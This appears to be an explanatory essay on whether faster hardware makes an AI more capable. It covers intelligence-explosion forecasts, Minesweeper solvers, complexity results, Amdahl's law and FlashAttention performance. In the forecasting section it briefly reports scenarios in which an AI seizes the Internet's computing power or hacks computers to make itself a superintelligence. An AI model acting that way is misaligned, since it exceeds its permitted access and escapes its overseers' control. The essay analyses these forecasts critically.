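# Whether More Powerful Hardware Automatically Lets an AI System Use Its Full Potential

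## The claim that better hardware releases an AI's full potential

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that moving an AI system to a much more powerful computer will make it much more capable. The assumption matters most in discussions of an intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe as AI of about human level leading fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The objection is that a program benefits from extra computing power only if its procedure can use it, so running Minesweeper on a supercomputer doesn't make it a more capable program.

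### The basic terms

The substrate is the hardware a program runs on: chips, memory and the wiring between them. The algorithm is the procedure the program follows. In a bakery, the ovens and worktops are the substrate and the recipe is the algorithm. A baker who takes the same recipe to a better-equipped bakery makes the same bread, though perhaps faster.

Compute is the amount of calculation a program does. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Compute is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. A slow computer that runs for a year may do as much calculation as a fast one does in an afternoon.

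Speed can be measured as latency, the time one result takes, or as throughput, the number of results produced per unit of time. If a loaf needs forty minutes in the oven, a second oven doubles the number of loaves baked per hour, but the first loaf still takes forty minutes.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, show the same split. They produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and must finish each token before starting the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, calculates this speed for the A100, an Nvidia AI chip that is now several years old. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but a matrix multiplication, the basic operation in these models, takes about 100 microseconds when it uses the chip efficiently. A model with a hundred layers needs at least two hundred of these multiplications in sequence, which takes 20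 milliseconds per token, or about fifty tokens a second for any one reader. The hardware can serve many other readers in the same 20 milliseconds, so throughput can be very high while latency hardly changes.

Capability means which tasks a system can do, and how reliably, under stated limits of time and cost. A translator who needs an hour per page can handle a contract but not a live meeting. Because the definition includes these limits, speed alone can sometimes add a capability. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the example of the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if sped up.

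### The claim as forecasters use it

The claim assumes a "seed AI", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) coined in 1998. François Chollet, an AI researcher who rejects the idea, summarised it as a first AI, slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, that begins a cycle of AIs designing better AIs until they surpass human intelligence by orders of magnitude. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agreed that this was more or less what he had meant.

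*Intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the term to include an AI that uses its abilities to seize all the computing power on the Internet. Even *Why AI may not foom*, a post that describes smooth growth as quite likely ("foom" is slang for sudden growth), concedes that an AI that hacked a large number of computers would probably use them to modify itself into a superintelligence.

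*Why might we expect a fast takeoff?* illustrates the claim with a hypothetical case in which Google builds a human-level AI on hardware like AlphaGo's, and the Chinese government moves it to TaihuLight. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, ran at about 0.5 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second). TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that was the world's fastest supercomputer at the time, could reach almost 100 petaflops, making it about 200 times as powerful.

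The AI might become more intelligent. How much more depends on how much intelligence benefits from extra computing, which differs from one process to another. An IQ of 20,000 seems unlikely, but the essay doesn't rule out 200 or 300. The main reason to expect any increase is that larger brains go with greater intelligence, both across species and among people. Alternatively, the AI might have exactly the same thoughts as before, two hundred times faster. An AI that had made one Einstein-sized discovery every five years would then make forty a year.

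The essay then supposes that the AI does research on AI, so that each discovery shortens the wait for the next by a tenth. The waits are 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on. Infinitely many such waits add up to 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days, so an AI that starts on 1 January would be making a discovery every second by about the end of March.

On the old machine, the first wait is five years, and the same series adds up to fifty years. The supercomputer divides every wait by two hundred but doesn't change the shape of the curve. That shape comes from assuming that every discovery shortens the next wait by another tenth, an assumption about software and about how hard discoveries are to find. The assumption is contested, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this type of growth, where the rate becomes infinite at a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed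 from economics suggest.

Other versions of the claim rely more on hardware speed. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and predicts that AI will keep a drastic speed advantage once it can do everything the smartest humans can. The figure is accurate for transistors, but it is a poor guide to how fast a model produces useful output. The discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* equates fifty tokens a second with perhaps twenty words a second, compared with about one for a quick typist. That is a large advantage, but far smaller than a factor of ten million.

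*Why AI may not foom* estimates the intelligence of a self-improving AI as roughly *u* × *h*, where *u* is the quality of the software and *h* is the capability of the hardware. Under this formula, two hundred times the hardware gives two hundred times the intelligence, whatever the quality of the software. A personal blog post, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, makes the claim most bluntly, saying that a machine-learning model such as GPT "can use up as much as you can give it". That may be true of training ever larger models, but a finished model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, somewhere between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP for leading models at the time of the clock-speed post.

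### The Minesweeper objection

Minesweeper is a small puzzle game that came with Windows for many years. The player uncovers squares on a grid, and each uncovered number shows how many mines lie in the neighbouring squares. The program places the mines, works out the numbers and waits for a click. On a supercomputer it would finish each of these jobs sooner and then wait for the same click. (Programs that *play* Minesweeper are a separate case, because a player can do better or worse.)

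As an argument about AI, the example needs four premises:

1. A program carries out only the steps that its algorithm specifies.
2. A faster machine changes when those steps happen, and not which steps happen.
3. Extra capacity therefore helps only if the algorithm has a use for it.
4. Some AI algorithms may have no use for it.

If all four hold, better hardware does not by itself guarantee a more capable AI.

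Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't rule out learning or self-modification, because the steps an algorithm specifies can include adjusting the program in response to data, or writing and running new code. Minesweeper contains no such instructions.

Premise 2 is false as a general rule, because hardware affects which steps some programs carry out. These programs follow instructions such as "keep searching until the time is up" or "fill whatever memory there is", and the standard example is a chess program playing against the clock. Such programs plainly have a use for extra capacity, so the objection can still hold, but premise 2 then applies only to programs whose steps do not depend on the machine. Even those programs can gain from better hardware. The speech recogniser on the Intel 286 might go through identical steps on a faster chip but finish in time for the result to be useful. So "a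 use for it" in premise 3 has to include meeting a deadline as well as doing more work.

Premise 4 is an empirical claim that has to be settled one algorithm at a time. Yampolskiy thinks that in practice extra memory or a faster processor improves almost any system, which would make Minesweeper the exception. He also gives checkers as an extreme case on the other side. Researchers have solved the game completely, so no change to the hardware or code can improve a program that plays the solution. The task itself sets this limit, or performance ceiling. A mediocre checkers program has a lower ceiling set by its code, which a programmer could raise.

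Alexander Kruel, a critic of intelligence-explosion forecasts who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, makes a related argument in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012). He rejects the inference that "with more processing power you can do more different things". He imagines a hundred leading scientists and military strategists sent back in time to defeat the Roman Empire. Their knowledge stands for what an AI could think up, and their machine guns stand for its supercomputer. Once their ammunition runs out, they cannot make more without modern industry. Kruel also doubts that a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer could reach modern physics by brute force, because nobody knows in advance where the conceptual breakthroughs lie, and many of them depend on experiments that cannot be sped up very much.

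Kruel's argument could succeed even if the Minesweeper objection failed, because the Babylonian, unlike the Minesweeper program, has many uses for extra capacity but lacks insight and experimental evidence. In *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, Kruel adds that each gain in intelligence may make the next gain require more computing power. In *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, he argues that the forecast needs several things to be true at once, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

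Some of his readers were not persuaded. One cited the 530 Spaniards who fought the Aztecs, and another recalled that the conquistadors climbed a volcano to get sulphur for gunpowder. On this view, an uploaded mind would have thousands of years of its own time to plan. A different commenter had guessed that a modern engineer stranded among the Romans would need about a century to get a computer working. Someone else pointed out that this meant a century of work by other people in the outside world, which fast thinking does not shorten by much. That seems right for tasks that need factories or laboratories, but less so for mathematics or programming, where most of the work can happen inside the computer.

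### What "automatically" and "full potential" can mean

People who say that better hardware "automatically" lets an AI use its full potential may mean one of two things. In the strong sense, any program can use its full potential once it runs on better hardware, without changes to its code. In the weak sense, this happens in practice because whoever paid for the new machine has good reason to adapt the software to it, or because the AI can adapt the software itself.

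In the strong sense, "full potential" is the best performance that any software could reach on a given machine with given information. It is specific to a task, such as playing checkers or forecasting the weather. In the weak sense, it is only the best performance that the program's own algorithm allows with enough time and memory.

| | Weak "full potential": the best this algorithm allows | Strong "full potential": the best any software could do |
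|---|---|---|
| Strong "automatically": nobody changes the program | Survives, but the gain may be zero | Defeated |
| Weak "automatically": somebody adapts the program | Survives | Survives, but needs separate evidence |

The top right-hand reading is a claim about every program, so Minesweeper alone is enough to refute it. The reading to its left still holds, but rather trivially, because Minesweeper already did everything its algorithm allows on a 1990s office computer. The *u* × *h* formula also fails as a law for all software, because increasing *h* increases the product without improving the game. It might still be a tolerable approximation for some systems over some range.

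The objection concerns a fixed program, so it does not apply to the bottom row, where the software changes. But when somebody rewrites an AI's software heavily enough, part of the credit for any improvement goes to the new software, and the old program's "potential" may have had little to do with it. If the owner of a supercomputer replaced Minesweeper with a weather model, the machine would do something far more impressive, though nobody would call that a gain for Minesweeper. Hardware overhang also belongs in this row. It means that enough hardware for a large gain already exists, but the software to use it does not.

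Most of the forecasts above rely on the weak sense of "automatically". The AI in the TaihuLight story reprograms itself after each discovery, and the AI that hacks its way to more computers uses them to modify itself. So the Minesweeper objection refutes the slogan but not the more careful forecasts. Those forecasts still need an argument that the AI in question is unlike Minesweeper, and the brain-size correlation is weak support for that. It comes from brains that evolved at their various sizes, whereas the scenario changes the hardware that one finished program runs on.

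### Three separate questions

In discussing the returns an AI might get from investing in its own abilities, Yudkowsky lists more computing power, faster computers and improved cognitive algorithms as separate investments. The TaihuLight story combines them, and it is easier to judge when each is considered separately.

The factor of two hundred compares the peak speeds of two machines. A program's actual speed also depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieves, and a program written for one kind of machine may achieve a much smaller share on another. The speed-up could therefore be far below two hundred, and some code might not run any faster.

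An AI that makes one discovery every five years would make forty a year on a faster computer only if thinking took up all of that time. If it spent most of the five years waiting for experiments, a faster computer would shorten only the remainder. Producing the same thoughts sooner also does not make them better. Yampolskiy takes up this point from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who holds that speed alone does not increase intelligence.

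Yampolskiy expects better hardware mostly to make a system faster, and thinks the system needs new algorithms to get better at improving itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as three feedback loops, any of which AI might come to drive. The software loop could in principle produce an intelligence explosion without any improvement in hardware.

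## What a supercomputer would change for Minesweeper

A supercomputer would not meaningfully improve Minesweeper itself, because the game only waits for clicks. A program that plays Minesweeper by choosing which cells to click may benefit from extra computation, but how much depends on its method.

### Three kinds of player

The simplest Minesweeper programs look at one uncovered number at a time. *Algorithmic Approaches to Playing Minesweeper* (Becerra, 2015) describes the two rules they follow. If the program has already marked as many mines around a number as the number indicates, the other covered neighbours are safe. If the number of unmarked covered neighbours equals the number of mines still to be found around it, all of those neighbours are mines. When neither rule applies anywhere on the board, the program guesses. This method takes almost no calculation, but it misses anything that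 can be deduced only by combining two or more numbers.

A second kind of player combines the numbers. In *Minesweeper as a Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, Studholme treats each covered cell as a variable that equals 1 if it holds a mine and 0 if it doesn't, so each uncovered number becomes an equation. If a + b + c + d = 2 and b + c = 1, then a + d = 1. After simplifying the equations, the program tries 0 and 1 in each remaining cell and backs up whenever an equation fails, until it has found every arrangement of mines that fits. A cell that is clear in all of them is safe to click.

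The third kind also calculates how likely each arrangement is, since arrangements with different numbers of mines are not equally likely, and may look ahead to what a click would reveal. Studholme's program treated the arrangements within a group of linked cells as equally likely, and it often overestimated the chance that a click was safe. In more than 111,000 guesses where it put the chance of a safe click among those cells at 80 to 84%, the click was safe only 73.6% of the time.

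Looking ahead matters because the safest click is not always the best one. Roos points out in *Minesweepr* that a riskier click may reveal enough to spare the player several later guesses. Roos's program calculates exact probabilities but considers only the next click.

### A guess worked out by hand

Suppose thirteen cells remain covered, and three of them hold mines. One uncovered number shows that exactly one of cells x and y holds a mine, and another shows the same for y and z. The other ten cells touch no uncovered number, so nothing distinguishes one from another.

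Neither local rule applies, because each number has one mine missing and two covered neighbours. Listing the arrangements leaves two possibilities:

- y is a mine, and x and z are clear. The other two mines are somewhere among the ten cells, which allows 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 placements.
- x and z are both mines, and y is clear. The one remaining mine is among the ten cells, which allows 10 placements.

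The game places mines at random, so all 55 placements are equally likely. Cell y is therefore a mine with probability 45/55, or 82%, and x and z are each mines with probability 10/55, or 18%.

A rule-based player that guesses among the three cells at random loses 39% of the time, the average of the cells' mine probabilities (82%, 18% and 18%). A player that finds both possibilities but treats them as equally likely does no better, because it rates every cell at 50%. A player that counts the placements will click x or z and lose 18% of the time.

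No player can do better on that click, and a supercomputer would only calculate the same 18% risk sooner. The ten other cells hold two mines in 45 of the placements and one mine in 10, which also comes to 18% per cell. A player that looks ahead can still break the tie in favor of x. If x is clear, y must be the mine and z must be safe, whereas a safe click among the ten might not show which of x, y and z are mines.

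### Published win rates

The standard expert board has 16 by 30 cells and 99 mines, so about one cell in five is a mine. The largest published trials come from hobbyists. In *MineSweeperProb*, the programmer b1f6c1c4 reports results for two settings of one solver, PSEQ and the much slower PSEQ-D256. MSCoach, who wrote another solver, posted results in July 2022.

| Player | Method | Games | Won | Running time |
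|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becerra, basic | Local rules, random guesses | 100,000 | 0.51% | Not reported |
| Becerra, improved | Local rules, better guesses | 100,000 | 1.32% | Not reported |
| Becerra, best | All consistent arrangements | 100,000 | 32.90% | Not reported |
| Studholme | All consistent arrangements | 10,000 | 34.0% | No total reported |
| Roos, basic | Exact probabilities, next click only | 100,000 | 33.1% | Not reported |
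| Roos, improved | The same, with ties going to corners | 100,000 | 37.8% | Not reported |
| b1f6c1c4, PSEQ | Faster setting | 200 million | 39.62% | About 15 hours, 8 cores |
| b1f6c1c4, PSEQ-D256 | Slower setting | 100 million | 40.05% | About 537 hours, 8 cores |
| MSCoach | Not described | 10 million | 41.04% | 5 hours 42 minutes |

The first click was safe in all of these trials. MSCoach does not state this rule, but its results on the two smaller standard boards imply it, since they nearly match b1f6c1c4's results under the same rule.

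By far the largest jump in the table, from about 1% to about 33%, comes from a change of algorithm. The better algorithm needs more calculation, but the local-rule player would still win about 1% of expert games on a supercomputer, because its two rules can't use the extra calculation.

Becerra's best player uses the algorithm that Studholme devised about fifteen years earlier and tested on a 400 MHz laptop. Becerra's version won slightly fewer games, even though computers had become much faster. This would make sense if the old laptop was already finishing nearly all of the algorithm's calculations.

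The two PSEQ settings show most directly how much extra computing helps. The faster one took about 0.27 milliseconds per game and the slower one about 19, or roughly 70 times as long. The slower setting's win rate was 0.43 percentage points higher, which is about one more win in every 230 games. With so many games, the gain is unlikely to be chance, but it is tiny for that much extra computing. MSCoach's solver won more often than either setting in about 2 milliseconds per game, though on an unspecified machine.

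Roos gained much more from a change that needs almost no computing. When several cells were equally safe, the program picked a corner instead of choosing at random, and its win rate rose from 33.1% to 37.8%. A corner has only three neighbours, so it is more likely to have no mines around it, and uncovering a cell with no neighbouring mines opens an area of the board. According to Minesweeper.info, the first click on an expert board opens an area 49.94% of the time in a corner and about 16% of the time in the middle.

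Applying all of a supercomputer's power to a single game would also be difficult. Zhang (2021) notes in *Parallel Minesweeper Solver* that much of a game has to happen in sequence, because the player needs the result of one click before choosing the next. Only the search between clicks can be divided among many processors.

### Kaye's proof and larger boards

On ordinary boards that search is usually small. In 600,000 games, Studholme's program had to solve many groups of linked cells. More than 99% of these groups had fewer than a thousand possible arrangements, although one had just over six million. Larger boards can require a far larger search, as Richard Kaye showed in *Minesweeper is NP-complete* (2000).

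Kaye studied the consistency problem, which is to decide whether any arrangement of mines could produce the numbers on a partly uncovered board. A program that could solve this problem quickly would play very well. It would test a cell by assuming a mine there and checking whether the board was still consistent. If not, the cell would be safe.

The problem belongs to a class called NP, which contains the yes/no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. In Minesweeper, the computer only has to compare the proposed mines with the numbers on the board. Finding a solution may be much harder. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, in the sense that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem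 in NP.

Kaye proved that consistency is NP-complete by building logic circuits out of Minesweeper positions. He started from SAT, which was already known to be NP-complete. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false inputs makes a given circuit's output true. A circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

Kaye's wire is a row of covered cells in pairs, with an uncovered 1 between neighbouring pairs and more 1s above and below the row. Each 1 touches exactly two covered cells, so exactly one of the two is a mine, as with x and y in the worked example. Knowing one cell therefore determines all the others along the wire, which leaves only two possible arrangements. Kaye let one stand for "true" and the other for "false".

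He then designed pieces that bend a wire, split it or reverse its value, and an AND gate whose output is true only when both inputs are. He could build any circuit from these pieces, including one with crossing wires. Finally, he forced the output wire to be true. The finished board is consistent exactly when some combination of inputs makes the original circuit's output true, so a quick consistency checker would also solve SAT quickly.

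Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-complete problem, and most mathematicians believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the time needed for the hardest boards grows faster than any fixed power of their size. If each extra undetermined cell doubled the work, a machine 200 times as fast, like the supercomputer in the TaihuLight story, could handle seven more of them in the same time.

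Better software can do more than that on many boards. Roos's program splits the board into groups of cells that don't affect one another and solves each group separately. For three groups with a thousand possible arrangements each, it would search three thousand arrangements instead of a billion combinations.

Kaye warned against reading too much into the result. Randomly placed mines are unlikely to form anything like his circuits, so a quick method might be good enough for the boards people play, even if it failed on the hardest ones.

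A player also doesn't strictly need to solve the consistency problem, because it already knows that the board is consistent. It only needs to find a cell that is certainly safe. *Complexity of Planar Graph Orientation Consistency, Promise-Inference, and Uniqueness* (Hendrickson and Tockman, 2024) proves that deciding whether such a cell exists is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, can be checked quickly. Earlier papers had claimed the same result, but Hendrickson and Tockman found and repaired a flaw that they believe affects every published proof.

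Planning through guesses appears to be harder still. *Minesweeper with Limited Moves*, by Gaspers, Rümmele and colleagues, shows that deciding whether a player can win with a given probability in a limited number of clicks is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Faster hardware would help a player look further ahead, but perfect look-ahead on a large board is probably out of reach.

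### Guesses that no hardware can avoid

Even a player with unlimited computing power would sometimes have to guess. Often two covered cells hold one mine between them, and uncovering other cells can't show which one has it. Studholme's program rated 102,296 of these guesses at even odds and got 51,117 right, or 50.0%. A faster machine would do no better on them, because the board doesn't contain the information needed to choose.

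All of the program's losses on the expert board came from wrong guesses. It won 5.4% of its 10,000 games without guessing and another 28.6% with successful guesses. It lost 12.1% on craps shoots, which are positions where no skill can improve the odds once they arise, and the remaining 53.9% on other guesses. Better play, such as choosing clicks that reveal more, could have avoided some of those other losses.

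More than twenty years later, MSCoach's solver won 509,882 (5.1%) of its 10 million expert games without guessing. That is very close to Studholme's figure, even though the newer solver wins more games overall. The share of games that logic alone can win seems to depend mainly on where the mines are.

Because of these guesses, no strategy can be sure of winning every game. *The Mine Sweeper Game Percolation and Complexity* (2014) defines a limit on performance for an infinite version of the game as the highest probability of winning that any strategy can achieve at a given density of mines. This limit does not depend on computing speed. Nobody seems to have calculated the exact limit for the ordinary expert board. The best solvers in the table win around 40% of games, which suggests that the limit may not be much higher, but they could also share a weakness that a better program would avoid.

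More information raises the highest achievable win rate. Under an easier rule that also keeps mines away from the neighbours of the first cell clicked, b1f6c1c4's faster setting won 52.78% of its expert games in about the same 15 hours. The rule change raised the win rate by 13 percentage points, compared with less than half a point from 70 times the computing. Kunz (2024) removed the need to guess altogether by developing ways to generate boards that a player can win by logic alone.

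### From Minesweeper to AI

Minesweeper shows that some algorithms cannot use extra computing power. The local-rule player is a better example of this than the game itself, because it has plenty of room to improve but would play no better on a faster machine.

The Minesweeper example cannot prove that AI systems are like the local-rule player. Even among Minesweeper players, the benefit of extra computing varies. PSEQ gained a little from it, and a solver facing a very large board might gain more. Chess engines can use extra time to search further ahead, and language models can calculate more before they answer.

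Missing information can limit an AI too, as in Kruel's example of the uploaded Babylonian mathematician. But a Minesweeper player can learn more only by clicking, and sometimes every click risks hitting a mine. An AI with a question about the world may be able to look up the answer or run an experiment, in which case the limit depends on how long that takes and what it costs.

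## Whether existing code runs faster on a new machine

A machine with 100 times the peak speed rarely runs old code 100 times faster. Peak speed is the number of calculations per second a machine would do if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the machine's specifications rather than timing a program. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture for an MIT programming course, Chen (2025) calculates it for a server that Amazon rents out. The server has 18 cores (a core is a part of a chip that can run a program by itself). Each core does 16 operations per clock tick, at 2.9 billion ticks a second, so the server's peak speed is about 836 billion operations a second, or 836 gigaflops.

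Existing code used to run faster on new machines without being changed. The clock speed of Apple's computers rose from 1 MHz in 1977 to 1.8 GHz in 2004, at similar prices, and a faster clock shortens nearly every step of every program. Around 2004 clock speeds stopped rising because the chips would have run too hot. Manufacturers began putting several cores on each chip instead, and a program runs faster on extra cores only if its work can be divided among them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's law*, Charles Leiserson, Tao Schardl and Neil Thompson of MIT point out that most existing software is still written for a processor that does one operation at a time.

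### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes one hour on one processor. A share *p* of that hour goes on work that many processors could split evenly between them. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. On *n* processors the serial part takes as long as ever, while the parallel part shrinks to *p*/*n*. The speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new one:

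S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part of a program limits how much additional processors can speed it up. If 90% of a one-hour job can run in parallel and the new machine has 1,000 processors, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 hours, a speed-up of 9.9. The six minutes of serial work account for nearly all of the remaining time, so adding more processors could not raise the speed-up above 10.

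| Parallel share of the work | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Unlimited processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A program can run 100 times faster on 1,000 processors only if serial steps take no more than about 0.9% of its original running time. The formula also applies to a machine that speeds up only one kind of work, where *n* is the factor by which that work gets faster.

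Amdahl's law is optimistic in leaving out the time that processors spend sending each other data and waiting for it to arrive. If 90% of the work can run in parallel and each processor adds communication time equal to 0.01% of the original running time, ten processors give a speed-up of 5.2 and a hundred give 8.4, but a thousand give only 5.0. Past a certain point, adding processors makes the program slower. Jobs that split into independent pieces mostly avoid this problem.

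### Gustafson's reply

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to contradict Amdahl's law. His group ran three scientific programs, which simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs' serial shares were 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

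The difference came from the size of the problem. Gustafson argued that hardly anyone outside academic research buys a bigger machine to run the same job. Users decide how long they will wait, then use a finer grid or more time steps to fill that time. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, while the time for loading the program and other serial tasks stays about the same.

His formula therefore starts from the time the job takes on the large machine. If *s* is the serial share of that time and *p* the parallel share, one processor would take *s* + *p* × *n* times as long to do the same job, where *n* is the number of processors in the large machine. With a 10% serial share and 1,000 processors, the speed-up is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.1.

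That figure is consistent with the 9.9 above. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson's serial percentage is a share of the running time on many processors rather than on one. If a job takes an hour on the large machine and six minutes of that are serial, one processor would take 54,006 minutes. The same six minutes are only 0.011% of that time, and with a serial share of 0.011%, Amdahl's formula also gives 900. The two laws give the same speedup for any particular job but rest on different assumptions about which job people will want to run.

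Amdahl's version applies when the job is fixed and the goal is to finish it sooner, as in choosing the next click on an ordinary Minesweeper board. Gustafson's applies when a bigger job is worth more than a small one, as in weather forecasting or training a larger AI model. Gustafson's reply also relies on a person or a program to enlarge the problem, so it supports only the weak sense of "automatically".

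Doing 900 times the calculation does not make a result 900 times as good. A weather model that halves its grid spacing in all three dimensions, and its time step as well, does sixteen times the work. At that rate, 900 times the calculation allows a grid about five and a half times finer.

### One matrix multiplication on two machines

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that transistors cannot get much smaller, and that better software, algorithms and chip designs are now the most promising sources of speed. Chen's lecture and one by Schardl, a co-author of that article, show how much speed bad software can waste. The task in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) is to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion operations. All the versions below ran on the 836-gigaflop server.

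| Version | Running time (seconds) | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | Under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 0.014% |
| The same, with the loops reordered | 178 | 0.09% |
| The same, with compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 0.3% |
| The same, with the loops split across the cores | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| Parallel, with the matrices cut into blocks | 1.3 | 12.6% |
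| The same, with the compiler using wide instructions | 0.70 | 23.5% |
| The same, with a programmer choosing the wide instructions | 0.39 | 41.7% |

The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first on identical hardware. Splitting the loops across 18 cores made the program 18 times as fast, the most Amdahl's law allows, because almost nothing in a matrix multiplication is serial. The remaining factor of roughly 3,000 came from using each core better. Python was slow because it interprets each statement as the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. A wide instruction does the same arithmetic on several numbers at once.

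Reordering the loops changes the order in which the program fetches numbers from memory, but not the arithmetic. A processor fetches neighbouring numbers together and keeps recent ones in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the core. Chen timed all six possible loop orders. In the fastest, which took 178 seconds, 1.0% of the program's requests missed the cache and went to main memory. In one of the two slowest, which took 3,057 seconds, 15.4% did.

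Schardl then ran the code on a newer server with 48 cores and a peak of 4,608 gigaflops, 5.5 times the old server's peak. This comes close to directly testing whether better hardware releases a program's potential. The version that cuts the matrices into blocks ran only 1.2 times as fast, taking 1.09 seconds instead of 1.30, and its utilisation fell from 12.6% to 2.7%. (The compiler may have differed between the two tests, so the ratio is approximate.) The version with hand-chosen wide instructions ran a little over three times as fast, taking about 0.12 seconds instead of 0.39, which is still short of the 5.5-fold increase in peak speed.

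New code written for the new machine ran in 0.052 seconds, reaching 58% of peak performance. Part of the improvement came from instructions that handle eight numbers at a time instead of four. The compiler avoided these instructions by default because Intel's chips lowered their clock speed when running them, and forcing the compiler to use them brought only a small gain. A programmer achieved most of the improvement by rearranging the calculation so that the cores accessed memory about half as often.

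In the same lecture, using both of the server's chips instead of one made the new code run 1.8 times as fast and Intel's own mathematics library run 1.4 times as fast. Communication between the chips is a likely reason that neither doubled its speed, although other shared resources could have contributed.

Few programs in daily use are as wasteful as the Python version, but small losses compound. Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson describe a program built from twenty layers of reused code, each 80% as efficient as code written for the purpose. Since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.01, the program wastes about 99% of the machine's capacity.

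### FlashAttention and successive Nvidia chips

Matrix multiplication is also the main operation in attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with other tokens in the text. Attention consists of two matrix multiplications with a step called softmax between them. Softmax turns raw scores into weights that add up to one, which requires computing an exponential for every score. A text of *N* tokens has *N* × *N* scores, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

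Standard attention code wrote the table of attention scores to the chip's main memory and then read it back. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention, which processes the table in tiles small enough to stay in the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. It produces the same result, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports a speed-up of two to three times.

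FlashAttention-2 used instructions from Nvidia's Ampere generation of chips, which includes the A100. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) found in *FlashAttention-3* that it reached only 35% of peak speed on the next generation's H100, while well-tuned code for plain matrix multiplication reached 80 to 90%. The old instructions were part of the problem. The larger part was that FlashAttention-2 had no explicit way to overlap work on the H100's separate units for multiplying matrices, computing exponentials and moving data, which can all run at the same time.

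The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. In a common configuration, attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix operations. Code that runs them one after the other leaves the matrix units idle for about a third of the time.

Shah and colleagues split the work between two groups of threads that take turns, so that one computes exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 teraflops (trillions of operations a second). With their other changes, the code ran at up to 740 teraflops, or 75% of peak.

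According to the developers' blog post on *FlashAttention-4*, Nvidia's next data-centre chip, the B200, has 2.25 times the H100's peak speed for 16-bit matrix operations, but it has no more exponential units than the H100, and its shared memory (the fast memory beside the arithmetic units) has the same bandwidth. By Amdahl's formula, if two-thirds of the time goes on multiplication and only that part becomes 2.25 times as fast, code that does the two steps in turn speeds up by a factor of 1.6.

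The new code computes some of the exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions, on units that would otherwise be mostly idle, and skips corrections too small to matter. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 1,613 teraflops, or 71% of the B200's peak, and up to 2.7 times the speed of a version in Triton, a more general programming language for such chips. The blog post compares the new code with FlashAttention-2 and several other libraries but not with FlashAttention-3, so it doesn't show how much the best H100 code would have lost on a B200.

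In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on FlashAttention-4's speed on the B200 by an average of 7.3% across 24 test cases, although one type of calculation became 1.5% slower. *FLAMIA* (2026) notes that the B300, a related chip, computes exponentials at twice the B200's rate per clock cycle, so the best division of work on a B200 may not be the best on a B300.

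Even chips in the same generation can need different code. The Blackwell generation includes the B200, a data-centre chip, and some consumer graphics cards. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention code written for the consumer chips cannot make full use of the data-centre ones, which have an extra on-chip memory and different matrix instructions.

Expert code for one generation of chips lost a factor of about two on the next, whereas the Python program in the matrix example was wasting a factor of tens of thousands from the start. How much speed people or an AI can recover by rewriting code therefore depends mostly on how good the old code was.

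### Number formats

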